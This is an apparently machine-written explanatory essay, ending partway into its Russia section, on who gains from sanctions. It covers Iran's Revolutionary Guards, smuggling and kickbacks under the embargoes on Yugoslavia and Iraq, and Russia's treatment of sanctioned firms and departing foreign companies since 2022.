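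Donald Trump's election in 2016 tested the opposite case, a sudden rise in the likelihood of sanctions, because he opposed the nuclear agreement and few people had expected him to win. On 9 November unconnected companies did 1.7 points worse than usual and connected ones 3.0 points worse. Draca and colleagues estimated from these results that lifting all the sanctions would raise the value of the connected holdings by about 15%, or $1.8 billion. That figure depends on some guesses, including that Trump's victory made renewed American sanctions 50 percentage points more likely.

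After the election, from November 2016 to May 2018, the connected companies responded to news about sanctions no more than the others did. One explanation is that sanctions policy had stopped hurting insiders more than everyone else. The news coverage had also changed, and now included Iranian missile tests and a confrontation at sea as well as diplomacy. The data end on the day that news of the American withdrawal from the agreement reached Tehran, so they don't cover the much harsher sanctions that followed.

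### What share prices leave out

Draca and colleagues conclude that Iran's leaders did not entirely escape the cost of sanctions. The evidence is strong for companies with a share price, but 69 of the 75 bodies they started with did not have one. Reuters estimated that Setad's property alone was worth $52 billion in 2008, more than four times the combined listed holdings of Setad and the Guards.

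Smuggling profits would not have to be enormous to outweigh the loss on shares. If investors value a company at five times its annual profit, a $1.8 billion loss of value corresponds to $360 million a year in lost profit. A member of parliament's 2007 estimate that the Guards' smuggling was worth $12 billion a year may have been far off, but a 3% margin on a trade of that size would bring in the same $360 million. Some of the trade would have existed without sanctions, because Iran's import duties and subsidised fuel also make smuggling profitable.

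Among companies listed on the Tehran exchange, sanctions hurt regime insiders more than others. But this comparison doesn't show how insiders fared relative to family workshops or teachers living on a salary. Draca and colleagues mention a 2006 *Wall Street Journal* article suggesting that American pressure on Iranian banks had hurt private firms with no ties to the regime and given hardliners a chance to buy them.

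### The military budget

The Guards also depend partly on public money. Sanctions can lower military spending by leaving the government with less money overall (the income effect), or raise it by making the government feel threatened (the security effect). Farzanegan (2023), in *Economic Sanctions and Military Expenditure in Iran*, reviews studies, most of them his own, on which effect was stronger in Iran.

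Farzanegan was partly answering a 2010 study by Chun of five oil-producing countries, including Iran. Chun found that defence budgets barely followed oil revenue, and that when revenue shrank they either grew or fell more slowly than revenue, so the armed forces might have less money but a larger share of what the state had left. Farzanegan used a longer run of Iranian data, from 1959 to 2007, and found nearly the reverse. After an unexpected drop in oil and gas income, military and security spending fell and stayed lower for five years. Other spending, including health and education, also dipped but then recovered, so the armed forces probably lost some of their share of the budget too.

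Both studies used lost oil income as a proxy for sanctions. Dizaji and Farzanegan (2021) measured sanctions directly, grading each year from 1960 to 2017 on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (extensive). They estimated that each step up the scale cut military spending by about 33% in the long run. The effect builds over time because each year's budget usually starts from the previous year's. In an invented example, sanctions cut spending by 10% in the first year, and 70% of each year's cut carries over to the next. The cuts of 10%, 7%, 4.9% and so on eventually add up to about 33%. If the 33% falls compound, the three steps from no sanctions to extensive ones would reduce military spending by about 70%.

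In the same study, sanctions imposed by the United States alone had no clear effect on military spending, while multilateral sanctions cut it by 77% in the long run.

The 77% estimate is somewhat doubtful because the study treats only one period, 2006 to 2015, as having multilateral sanctions, so the estimate may also capture anything else unusual about those years. The study also holds GDP and oil income constant. Farzanegan explains the remaining effect as an income effect, which is odd because sanctions would squeeze the budget mainly by reducing oil income.

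A later study by Farzanegan (2022) is easier to interpret. It estimates how much Iran would have spent on its military without the 2012 oil embargoes, using a "synthetic Iran" made from a weighted average of Angola (44%), Nigeria (33%), Ecuador (18%) and Saudi Arabia (5%). The weights were chosen so that the average closely tracked Iran's military spending per person before the embargoes. Afterwards, spending kept climbing in the synthetic Iran but slowed in the real one. The gap averaged $117 per person a year from 2013 to 2015, or roughly $9 billion a year for Iran's population of about 78 million.

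Farzanegan left out countries that had been through wars, revolutions or sanctions, since they would make poor comparisons. But he kept Nigeria, which had its own reasons to spend more on soldiers because it was fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in those years. That could make the gap look too large. Even if the true gap were only a third of the estimate, it would be $3 billion a year, far more than the $360 million a year in the share-price example.

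The military budget differs from the Guards' income, however, because it also pays for the regular army and leaves out what the Guards earn for themselves, including the hard currency that Jalilvand says they now collect directly. A force with its own oil sales can keep buying equipment while its official budget shrinks. Farzanegan adds that a government may spend more on security even as its oil income falls, because people may rebel if it responds by raising taxes and cutting subsidies.

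### Who else lost

Whether the Guards gained in relative terms depends on how much other Iranians lost. In 2012 Iran's GDP fell by 7.4% and inflation passed 25%. One study that Farzanegan reviews found that small and medium-sized firms survived by cutting marketing and research, and another found that sanctions put extra pressure on employed women.

Farzanegan and the economist Nader Habibi also used the synthetic method to study Iran's middle class. They estimated that between 2012 and 2019 its share of the population was on average about 17 percentage points smaller than it would have been without sanctions. Some of that loss may be due to bad government, because the method attributes to sanctions everything that went wrong in Iran after 2012 but not in the comparison countries. Whatever the cause, many of the people who dropped out of the middle class might otherwise have started firms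 to compete with the Guards or given money to politicians who opposed them.

The invented figures below show how all these findings could be true at once.

| Yearly income | Before sanctions | Under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: listed companies | 100 | 80 |
| Agency: budget and state contracts | 100 | 70 |
| Agency: smuggling | 20 | 50 |
| **Agency total** | **220** | **200** |
| Others: listed companies | 100 | 90 |
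| Others: small firms and wages | 680 | 510 |
| **Others total** | **780** | **600** |
| **Agency's share of all income** | **22%** | **25%** |

The agency's listed companies lose 20%, twice as much as other listed companies, which is similar to the pattern in Tehran. Its budget also shrinks. The agency is 20% poorer, but its share of the economy grows because small firms and wage earners lose a quarter of their income.

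Now suppose smuggling brings in 80 instead of 50. The agency then has 230, more than before the sanctions. Share prices and the military budget would look the same, so neither measure can rule out that the Guards gained overall. But if Farzanegan's $9 billion is even roughly right, their hidden income would have had to grow by billions of dollars a year for that to happen. It is more likely that from 2012 to 2015 the Guards lost in absolute terms but gained in relative terms.

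### The deal of June 2026

If the Guards had grown rich on sanctions, one would expect them to resist a deal that lifted the sanctions. They had the chance in June 2026, when Trump and President Pezeshkian, after mediation by Pakistan, signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war and begin 60 days of talks on a final agreement.

Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), first published by Al Jazeera, lists the memorandum's terms. The United States would end its naval blockade within 30 days, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, give Iran access to frozen funds and start work on a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion. Iran would clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz and let commercial ships through free of charge for 60 days. It also repeated that it would not seek nuclear weapons and agreed to negotiate over uranium enrichment. American officials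 described narrower sanctions relief in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). They said the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and Iran would have to at least dilute its enriched uranium.

The Guards signalled support for the deal, Hafezi and McDowall reported in a Reuters story also carried by Ynetnews. Their senior Iranian sources expected the Guards to benefit from it. The oil waivers would help them even if the talks went no further. If foreign investors returned, Iranian law would require them to take local partners, and the Guards had so many companies that investors would struggle to avoid them. One source also described the rising cost of evading sanctions, which would make legal oil sales more attractive to the Guards than they had been a decade earlier.

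Other reports describe the Guards as opponents of a deal. On 14 June, Israel National News' *Senior Iranian leader blocks agreement* (2026) called their commander, Ahmad Vahidi, a major obstacle to an agreement, but the outlet is strongly hostile to Iran, and the two presidents signed within days. Stephen N R's *Why Iran's hardliners keep blocking a US deal* lists the Guards, conservative members of parliament and clerics among the groups resisting compromise. The analysts quoted in eNCA's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026) agreed that some Iranian leaders opposed the talks but doubted that these leaders could derail the talks on their own.

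Even if the Guards did support the memorandum, that is limited evidence that they gain from the removal of sanctions. By June, American warships were turning back Iran's tankers and the bombing might resume, so the alternative to a deal was worse than the sort of sanctions the Guards had learned to evade. Their support would suggest that they preferred the memorandum to a blockade, but they might still have preferred ordinary sanctions to open trade.

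### A limited deal or a wide opening

Two weeks before the signing, Jalilvand expected the people who control Iran's economy to accept a limited deal, because they could gain from oil exports, foreign trade and unfrozen funds without facing many new competitors. But a far-reaching agreement would bring in foreign companies, and he thought the Guards would struggle to stay dominant against them. He also thought Iran's leaders believed they had more leverage over Washington than before, and so had less reason to make concessions.

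The share prices from 2012 to 2015 count somewhat against this view. Investors were responding to the prospect of a fairly wide opening, with oil and banking sanctions lifted and European companies returning. They still expected companies connected to the Guards and Setad to gain more than unconnected ones. After the agreement took effect, a company linked to the Guards got a share of a large foreign oil contract. But no share price measured the value of Khatam al-Anbiya's no-bid contracts, which were the ones Shell or Total might have taken back.

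American law may also protect the Guards from some of that competition. A 2016 law lets victims of terrorism sue American companies for helping groups accused of it, such as the Guards. Jeremy Paner, a former sanctions investigator at the US Treasury, told Hafezi and McDowall that American companies would face this risk in Iran even if Washington authorised the oil trade. Jalilvand notes that international banks often avoided Iranian customers altogether because they could not tell who was behind them. If companies stay away again, sanctions relief could bring in oil money without many foreign rivals. That would be close to the limited deal Jalilvand thinks the Guards want.

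### How the memorandum collapsed

The memorandum never got far enough to show whether the Guards would accept a wide opening. The United States issued the 60-day oil waiver on 22 June (Gulf Times, *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran*, 2026) and revoked it on 7 July, after three tankers were struck in the Strait of Hormuz (Gulf Times, *US revokes Iran oil waiver*, 2026). The blockade resumed a week later.

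The quarrel grew out of the memorandum's fifth article. Under it, Iran was to use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass safely, free of charge "for 60 days only", and Iran and Oman were to negotiate the strait's future management. Iran took this to mean it could decide which route ships used, and it attacked several that used another. The United States then resumed its air strikes. Joey Hood, a former State Department official, said poor drafting had given Iran room to claim sovereignty over the strait. The memorandum also provided for an end to the fighting in Lebanon, and Israel's continuing strikes there added to the tension.

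The Jerusalem Post's *Iran president, IRGC clash over priorities, threatening US-Iran negotiations* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Pezeshkian's priority was reviving the economy, while the Guards cared more about keeping control of Hormuz. One could read this as the Guards wrecking a settlement to protect their income. That would make financial sense if they expected to keep the shipping fees for themselves. For example, they would earn more from keeping all of 50 in fees than from receiving a fifth of 200 in oil income, which is 40.

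But the strait is also Iran's best weapon against another attack, so an officer with no interest in money might have made the same choice. The choice cost Iran money in the short run, since it lost the oil waiver after 15 days, during a period when it had promised not to charge ships. The episode suggests that the Guards can obstruct a deal when it threatens something they value, but it does not show that they wanted to keep the sanctions.

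The memorandum expired on 17 August without a final agreement. In late September the two sides communicated through mediators at the UN General Assembly, which CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) described as their first contact in months. Later talks through Qatar also ended without a breakthrough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*.

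Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that on 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for new negotiations. In an interview that Iranian state media published the same day, Ali Azmaei, who commands the Guards' navy, said that the strait remained closed and that Iran would break the American blockade. A day later, Araghchi said the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven demands or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides discuss them, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

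By Azmaei's own count, traffic through Hormuz had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day, about 5% of the old level. That leaves very few ships to charge, and the blockade has stopped nearly all exports of the oil that the Guards might have sold covertly. If income were their main concern, they would have had good reason to press for a settlement by then, unless they expected Washington to give way first.

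## Smuggling and state power in Yugoslavia and Iraq under UN embargo

Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia and Saddam Hussein's Iraq also spent years under embargo. Unlike Iran's Revolutionary Guards, both rulers lost power, and investigators then obtained customs receipts, bank records and ministry files. These documents show who collected the money much more clearly than any evidence from Iran does.

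The UN banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, as the country was breaking up. In May 1992 it banned nearly all trade with what was left, Serbia and Montenegro, because Belgrade was backing the Serb side in the Bosnian war. The Security Council suspended the trade embargo in November 1995, after the Dayton peace talks.

### How fuel reached Serbia

Serbia could feed itself but had to import most of its oil. Maass's *As Sanctions Bite, Serbs Look Warily Toward Winter* describes how smugglers relied on false papers in the first months of the embargo. Because the Danube runs through Serbia, a barge needed only a certificate naming a customer further along the river, and its crew could unload in Serbian waters. Tanker drivers swapped their Serbian number plates for Bosnian ones and filled up in Hungary or Romania. Belgrade companies reportedly placed orders through bogus subsidiaries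 they had set up in Bosnia and Macedonia, which the trade embargo did not cover.

Another route ran across Lake Shkodër, between Albania and Montenegro. Strazzari (2007), in *The Decade Horribilis*, cites estimates that in 1993 and 1994 about 200 boats crossed it each day, in a fuel trade worth around $1 million a day. Nearly 500,000 litres of fuel a day also crossed the nearby river Buna with the help of local customs officers and police. The boats returned with goods such as Serbian flour. Newspapers close to the Albanian opposition claimed that the presidents of Albania and Montenegro had personally agreed to the traffic.

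The Independent, quoting the Belgrade magazine *Nin*, put the price of a litre of fuel at 0.7 German marks in Albania and 1.3 marks for bulk buyers in Montenegro. A state garage in Belgrade charged 3.06 marks. If half a million litres a day had gone all the way to Belgrade, the boatmen and their protectors would have shared 300,000 marks a day before costs, and the people who moved and sold the fuel inside Yugoslavia would have shared 880,000. Bringing the fuel across the border was therefore probably less lucrative than transporting and selling it afterwards. The fuel would have sold for about 1.5 million marks a day, or roughly $900,000, so the $1 million estimate looks more like turnover than profit.

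An importer could choose among several protectors, according to IWPR's *Arkan's Smuggling Empire*, which a Belgrade journalist wrote days after the murder of the warlord and smuggler Željko Ražnatović (Arkan) in January 2000. State officials got the paperwork done quickly but took a large cut. Montenegrin suppliers delivered reliably but wanted foreign currency. Private firms tied to criminal clans depended on bribing clerks.

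Arkan's militia had fought in Croatia and Bosnia, and his reputation helped him in business. Nobody interfered with tankers that carried his company's stickers, so he could rent them to other smugglers when he didn't want to sell fuel himself. Friends in the police let him see their files, which often gave him an advantage over his rivals.

Smugglers also needed foreign currency to pay their suppliers, and much of it came from ordinary people's savings. Strazzari describes how a private bank, Dafiment, gave street money-changers freshly printed dinars to buy up foreign currency during the hyperinflation. Thousands of people lost their savings when another private bank, Jugoskandik, collapsed.

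### The customs chief's receipts

In 1994 Milošević put Mihalj Kertes, a loyal ally, in charge of federal customs. Kertes collected semi-legal levies at the border, confiscated goods and passed the proceeds to Milošević and his aides. Serbian investigators estimated that as much as $4 billion reached Milošević's inner circle through him between 1994 and 2000, according to Time's *The Song of the Insider*. Kertes kept receipts, and one of the last, for 2 million marks, was dated the day before the uprising that removed Milošević. The armed men who raided Kertes's office found $1.3 million in cash, 15 sniper rifles and 7 kilograms of heroin.

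Some of the money paid for war. When Serbian prosecutors accused Milošević in 2001 of misusing customs receipts, he replied in writing that he had spent the money on the Serb armies in Bosnia and Croatia and kept it out of the federal accounts because it was a state secret. A man accused of theft has an obvious reason to say he spent the money on the nation, but his answer also helped the war crimes prosecutors in The Hague, as IWPR's *Documents Reveal Milosevic Support for Croatian and Bosnian Serb Armies* points out, and that makes it more believable.

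The $4 billion does not measure what the embargo earned for the regime, because Kertes ran customs for less than two years of the trade embargo and nearly five years after it. Yugoslavia remained cut off from international lenders in those later years, and Western governments added new sanctions from 1998, but ordinary trade was legal for much of that time. Controlling the border was evidently profitable even without a UN ban.

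Milošević's government also created shortages. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Sanctions and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* describes internal restrictions that limited the supply of goods, including medicines, and raised the profits of importers with government connections. Under the embargo, Milošević could let people blame foreigners for his own restrictions as well as the UN's.

Even so, Milošević seems to have wanted the embargo lifted. In August 1994 he closed the border with the Bosnian Serbs because they had rejected a peace plan, and the UN rewarded him by easing restrictions on flights and sport. Sanctions relief was one of his main aims at Dayton. The men who ran the smuggling may not have wanted the embargo to end. In a 2002 talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Criminalized Conflict*, the political scientist Peter Andreas argued that embargo-busting profits gave some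 people an interest in prolonging both the war and the sanctions.

### Montenegro's cigarettes

Montenegro's government ran the cigarette trade more openly, though sanctions explain less of it. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, obtained Italian court records in which prosecutors alleged that speedboats carried 100,000 cases of cigarettes a month from Montenegro to Italy between 1994 and 2002. Mafia groups then sold the cigarettes untaxed in Italy. A Montenegrin state company, MTT, allegedly controlled the business and collected a "transit tax".

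According to testimony in the records, the Italians paid $63 a case, of which $30 went to the company that ran the warehouse and the rest to private accounts. Part of the tax, at first three marks a case, was allegedly entered in the accounts of Montenegro's National Security Service without legal authority. At 100,000 cases a month, that would have been 3.6 million marks a year, a useful sum for the intelligence service of a republic of 600,000 people.

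Milo Djukanović was prime minister or president for nearly all of this period. Italian prosecutors accused him of running the scheme, which he denied. In 2009 they dropped him from the indictment because he had diplomatic immunity. He has said that Montenegro needed the cash because of sanctions and that he made no personal profit.

A former friend of Djukanović who had fallen out with him cited estimates that the government was earning up to $700 million a year from cigarettes by the late 1990s. But prosecutors thought the boats carried 100,000 cases a month, which at $63 a case comes to about $76 million a year. Either the boats carried far more than that or the estimates are much too high.

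Italy's heavy tobacco taxes made these cigarettes worth smuggling, and would have done so even without the embargo on Yugoslavia. Sanctions may have made Montenegro's leaders more eager to take part, but the trade continued for more than six years after the UN suspended the embargo.

### Crime during and after sanctions

In 2005 Andreas published a framework that sorts such effects by place (inside the target country or in its neighbours) and by time (during sanctions or afterwards). The table applies his four categories to examples from the Balkans.

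| | During sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside Yugoslavia** | Officials sell protection to smugglers, and households buy petrol at the roadside | Smugglers keep their money and their friends in the police |
| **In neighbouring countries** | Border officials let fuel through, and front companies order it for Serbian buyers | The same routes carry untaxed petrol, drugs and migrants |

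Andreas argues that sanctions can bring political leaders, organised criminals and foreign smugglers into a partnership that outlasts the sanctions. Strazzari gives some support to this argument as it applies to neighbours. Routes opened to smuggle petrol and cigarettes soon carried drugs and weapons, and petrol smuggling was still a major part of Kosovo's economy ten years later.

To separate the effects of sanctions from those of war, Andreas compares Serbia with Croatia, another former Yugoslav republic that went to war but faced only the arms embargo. He finds that the criminal effects in Croatia were substantial but milder and confined to a narrower part of the economy. Croatian drivers could still buy petrol legally, for example, while Serbian drivers might have to buy it from street sellers in old Coca-Cola bottles. The narrower effects in Croatia fit Strazzari's account, in which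 much of the country's corruption surrounded the purchase of weapons. Croats abroad paid up to 150 million marks into a Geneva bank account for Croatia's defence, and Italian investigators broke up one arms-smuggling channel worth an estimated $50 million. Some of the émigré groups involved later profited greatly from the privatisation of state companies.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the trade embargo, because Croatia also benefited from wealthy emigrants and friendlier relations with the West. Strazzari reports that Western secret services helped weapons get through. Two countries are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

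The arms embargo also applied to Bosnia, where criminal gangs helped defend Sarajevo at the start of the siege. Smuggled weapons later allowed the Bosnian army to recover territory, which made Serb leaders more willing to negotiate. Andreas therefore thinks the embargo's failure helped end the war. Some of the people who had organised the supplies then became a new elite with close ties to the nationalist parties, and an amnesty covered illegal wartime trade.

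### The murder of Zoran Djindjić

On 12 March 2003 a sniper killed Serbia's prime minister, Zoran Djindjić, outside the government building in Belgrade. Djindjić had helped overthrow Milošević and had sent him to The Hague, and he was preparing to move against organised crime. In 2007 a Belgrade court convicted twelve men, including members of a gang called the Zemun clan and of the Special Operations Unit, an armed police force known as the Red Berets. The unit's former commander, Milorad Ulemek, who had once served in Arkan's militia, had organised the plot.

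The new government left the Red Berets intact, partly because Ulemek had agreed not to use them against the crowds in October 2000. Elected leaders did not fully control the police. A year later the unit blocked a Belgrade motorway with armoured vehicles to protest the arrest of war crimes suspects, and the government replaced the head of State Security.

The embargo's contribution to this is harder to determine. Strazzari traces the ties between gangsters and the secret police to the late 1960s, when Yugoslavia's services began recruiting criminals to attack political enemies abroad. State Security created the Red Berets in 1991, a year before the trade embargo, to fight in Croatia. The Zemun clan made its money mainly from drugs and kidnapping.

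Strazzari adds that war and sanctions led the state to work with local gangs that had no earlier connection to the secret police. Kertes, who controlled the customs money, had reportedly also helped organise the Red Berets. The embargo probably made some of these people richer and gave them more protectors, but the war had already given them weapons and official status. After the murder, police detained over 10,000 people and the government disbanded the Red Berets. Some critics noted that officials leading the crackdown had previously done little about organised crime.

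### Iraq's ration cards

Iraq came under a UN trade embargo in August 1990, four days after it invaded Kuwait. The country had imported most of its food, and within weeks the government began rationing food. Each household registered for a card and collected flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil every month from a local shopkeeper who worked for the Trade Ministry.

Rationing cost the government money, but it also gave Saddam power over people who could not afford to buy food elsewhere. The ministry had a list of nearly every household and could decide what each one received. When Iraqi forces withdrew from the Kurdish north in October 1991, Baghdad cut off most of the region's food and fuel.

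The UN offered in 1991 to let Iraq sell some oil for food and medicine, but Saddam refused because the UN would control the proceeds. By 1996 the economy was much weaker, and he accepted a similar offer, the Oil-for-Food Programme. Buyers paid into a UN account, and the UN spent the money on approved goods, war compensation and its own costs. In most of the country, though, Saddam's ministries still handed out the food. The programme relieved hunger and gave the government more to distribute.

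### Turning UN money into cash

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme and was allowed to choose the buyers. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), a report by the UN's Independent Inquiry Committee under former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, explains how Iraq used that freedom. It gave the right to buy oil to companies from friendly countries and to foreigners who campaigned against sanctions. Many recipients had no use for oil, so they sold their allocations to trading companies at a profit. Companies from Russia and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, bought the most oil, with Russian companies first at nearly a third of the total.

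Heaton (2005) also found that Iraq used cheap oil to reward its supporters and that Security Council members received more of it, but noted that nobody may ever be able to prove Iraq was buying votes.

These favours were valuable because the official price was often below the market price. From autumn 2000, Iraq demanded a secret "surcharge" of 10 to 30 cents a barrel, paid into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies. Suppose a barrel is worth $25 and the official price is $24.50. A buyer who pays a 30-cent surcharge keeps 20 cents of the difference, the regime gets 30 cents to spend as it likes, and the UN account receives 50 cents less than the oil is worth.

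The surcharges brought in $228.8 million over two years. They ended after members of the UN sanctions committee began setting the price retroactively, which made it hard for buyers to count on a discount large enough to cover them.

Iraq made much more from the companies that sold it goods. In 1999 it began charging them inflated fees for transport from the port of Umm Qasr, and in 2000 it added a general charge of about 10%, often labelled "after-sales service". A supplier with goods worth 100 would invoice the UN for 110 and secretly send 10 to an Iraqi account. The supplier lost nothing, since the extra 10 came from Iraq's own oil money, and the regime moved that money from the UN's control into its own. The inquiry linked such kickbacks to contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers and put the total at more than $1.5 billion.

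The economists Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, used oil prices to estimate how much Iraq took in bribes under the Oil-for-Food programme, because the bribes themselves were secret. They compared the price of Iraqi oil with the prices of very similar oils before and during the programme. If Iraq was underpricing its oil to attract bribes, the gap should have widened, and it did. They estimated that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes, or 2% of its oil revenue.

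That is more than five times the surcharges found by the Volcker inquiry. The price gap measures how much buyers stood to gain, but not how much they gave back, so the estimate depends on an assumption about Iraq's share. In a working-paper version, Hsieh and Moretti (2005) put the total gain from underpricing at $5 billion and Iraq's share at $0.7 billion to $2 billion. On those figures, most of the money went to oil buyers and middlemen, so underpricing would have been a better way to win allies than to raise cash.

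### How much Saddam's government collected

Most of the illicit money came from oil that Iraq sold outside the programme, by truck, pipeline and ship. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the American invasion of 2003, carried out the other main investigation. Its final report is usually named after the group's head, Charles Duelfer.

| Investigation | What it counted | Amount |
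|---|---|---|
| Volcker inquiry | Surcharges on oil | $0.23 billion |
| Volcker inquiry | Kickbacks on goods | $1.55 billion |
| Volcker inquiry | Oil smuggled outside the programme | $10.99 billion |
| Duelfer report | All illicit income, 1991–2003 | $10.9 billion |
| Hsieh and Moretti | Bribes from underpriced oil | $1.3 billion |

The two figures near $11 billion measure different things. The Volcker figure, published in a summary on ReliefWeb, covers only smuggled oil, and adding surcharges and kickbacks brings the inquiry's total to about $12.8 billion. The Duelfer figure already includes surcharges and kickbacks. Hsieh and Moretti's estimate overlaps with the surcharges, so it cannot simply be added to the other figures.

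About $8 billion of Duelfer's total came from trade agreements with other governments, including more than $4.4 billion from Jordan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*. The United States and other Security Council members knew that Jordan and Turkey were buying Iraqi oil and let them continue because both were allies whose economies the embargo had hurt.

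The income also grew as the embargo loosened. The Iraq Survey Group describes a deep slump after 1990 and a recovery from 1996 to 2000. It attributes the recovery to the Oil-for-Food Programme, trade with neighbours and illicit oil profits. Surcharges and kickbacks were not possible before the programme because there were no legal contracts to skim from.

Iraq earned roughly $14 billion a year from oil just before the embargo. At that rate, it lost about $84 billion from 1991 to 1996, when it exported almost no oil legally. The $10.9 billion that Duelfer's team counted over twelve years would replace only about an eighth of that. War damage and changing oil prices make the comparison rough, but the gap is so large that Saddam's government must have lost a lot of money overall.

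### A weaker army and better-paid guards

Iraq's armed forces shrank from about a million soldiers in 1990 to about 400,000 by 2002, when they had fewer than half as many tanks as in 1990. The 1991 war destroyed much of their equipment, and the embargo made it very hard to replace. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

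Illicit money slowed the decline. The Iraq Survey Group describes a front company, Al-Basha'ir, that bought military goods abroad for the Military Industrialization Commission, the state body in charge of weapons production. A former intelligence officer ran the company, and many of its staff also worked for the intelligence service. From 1998, Al-Basha'ir and similar buyers found new suppliers in countries such as Russia, Belarus and North Korea, where high profits and weak export controls made sellers willing to take the risk.

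Saddam also gave the units closest to him a larger share of military spending as the army as a whole lost money and power. Ordinary conscripts went hungry while the Special Republican Guard, which protected him, got better pay and equipment. In the mid-1990s his son Uday set up a new militia, the Fedayeen Saddam.

### Criminal partners and family members

Milošević shared the profits with criminals, while Saddam mostly kept them within the state and his family. The kind of trade may explain much of the difference. Serbia had to bring in many different goods across its borders with seven countries, which required boatmen, lorry drivers and gangs who knew the back roads. Iraq was mainly selling oil, which came from state-owned wells and passed through a single state marketing company, so Saddam could decide personally who received it. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, his vice-president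 and oil minister had to persuade him before American companies got any.

Saddam did not fully control the smuggling. Trucks carrying fuel to Turkey passed through territory held by the Kurdistan Democratic Party, which opposed him and taxed them. This fits Mertens's point that a regime's opponents can also collect the rents. Keeping the business in the family did not prevent quarrels either. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons industry, fled to Jordan after a feud with Uday. Saddam's relatives killed him when he returned.

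Milošević's partners had their own money and armed men, so they could survive without him and threaten the government that followed. Saddam's network depended much more on him. But the two cases cannot be compared much beyond 2003, because the American occupation dissolved Iraq's army and intelligence services. Both the invasion and the embargo contributed to whatever crime followed in Iraq.

### What would have happened without sanctions

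Serbia would probably have had serious organised crime even without the embargo. Kemp (2017), in *Crooked Kaleidoscope*, points out that the Balkans lie on the main heroin route from Afghanistan to Western Europe and have weak governments and poorly guarded borders. Hajdinjak (2002), in *Kontrabandnite kanali v Jugoiztočna Evropa*, a Bulgarian study of smuggling, stresses that the Yugoslav wars had a decisive effect on the region's criminal networks.

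The end of socialism also let whoever held political power decide who got the country's firms, which had formally been "social property" managed by their workers. Yugoslavia had abandoned Soviet-style central planning in the early 1950s, and Strazzari argues that the system of worker management had already produced local elites who traded favours, usually along ethnic lines.

Bulgaria had neither a war nor an embargo, but former members of its security services became leading figures in organised crime, and gangsters fought in the streets of Sofia in 2002 and 2003. It is also an imperfect comparison, because some of its smugglers had made money by supplying Serbia. Still, Bulgaria and Croatia suggest that sanctions were not needed to bring gangsters and secret policemen together. The embargo on Yugoslavia brought fuel and other everyday goods into their business and made the government depend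 on them for those goods.

Iraq had no collapse of central planning, and Saddam had controlled the economy and the security services long before 1990. Without the embargo, he could have spent the oil money on rebuilding his army, without paying foreign middlemen to recover a little of it. He would also have had less reason to put nearly every household on a ration list. The ration system outlasted both the embargo and Saddam, and later Iraqi governments, which had far more oil money, found it too popular to abolish.

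## Russia since 2022: who received the companies and the trade routes

Russia had been under Western sanctions for eight years when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned specific people, banks and companies, and the Russian government learned to protect the ones it needed most.

Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 companies and more than 2,000 subsidiaries worldwide. They compared each with peers in the same country and industry, so that the collapse in the oil price at the time would not distort the results. After the sanctions, the average targeted company lost about a quarter of its revenue, more than half of its asset value and a third of its staff relative to its peers. Companies that the Russian government had already labelled strategic largely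 escaped these losses.

Their model shows who pays for the protection. Sanctions cut a company off from some imported parts, which raises its cost per unit, *c*. The company sells *q* units to the public and *g* units to the state. The state's expected benefit, E[Γ], then falls as follows:

∂E[Γ]/∂c = −E[g] for an ordinary company

∂E[Γ]/∂c = −E[q + g] for a strategic company

Suppose sanctions raise the cost of each unit by 1, and a company sells 60 units to the public and 40 to the state. An ordinary company loses 60 and the state loses 40. But if the state needs the goods so badly that it would nationalise the company to keep them coming, the state bears the whole 100. The threat of nationalisation also lets the state take all the company's profit, with or without sanctions, so its owners are no richer than before.

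Nigmatulina found that sanctioned firms gained capital relative to other firms, while Ahn and Ludema found that the average sanctioned firm shrank. Ahn and Ludema wrote in 2017 and included companies outside Russia. Nigmatulina followed Russian firms until 2020, so state help had more time to reach them. Both studies found that the state took on part of the cost of sanctions.

*Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that sanctions reduced what the Kremlin could hand out to the elite after 2022, so seized property became a more important reward.

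### Foreign companies that left

About 1,500 foreign companies held assets in Russia at the time of the invasion, and more than 500 had left completely by July 2025. The government made leaving harder in stages (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In August 2022 President Vladimir Putin barred investors from "unfriendly" countries from selling stakes in strategic energy and financial companies without his permission. In December the government told departing companies to sell for no more than half of market value, and in March 2023 it also required them to pay money to the treasury.

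By 2025 the compulsory discount had reached 60% and the payment to the treasury 35%. The buyer of a factory worth 100 would pay 40, and if the seller had to give the treasury 35% of the full value, the seller would keep 5. The buyer would gain 60, compared with the treasury's 35. A government commission has to approve the sale, so officials can influence who makes that gain.

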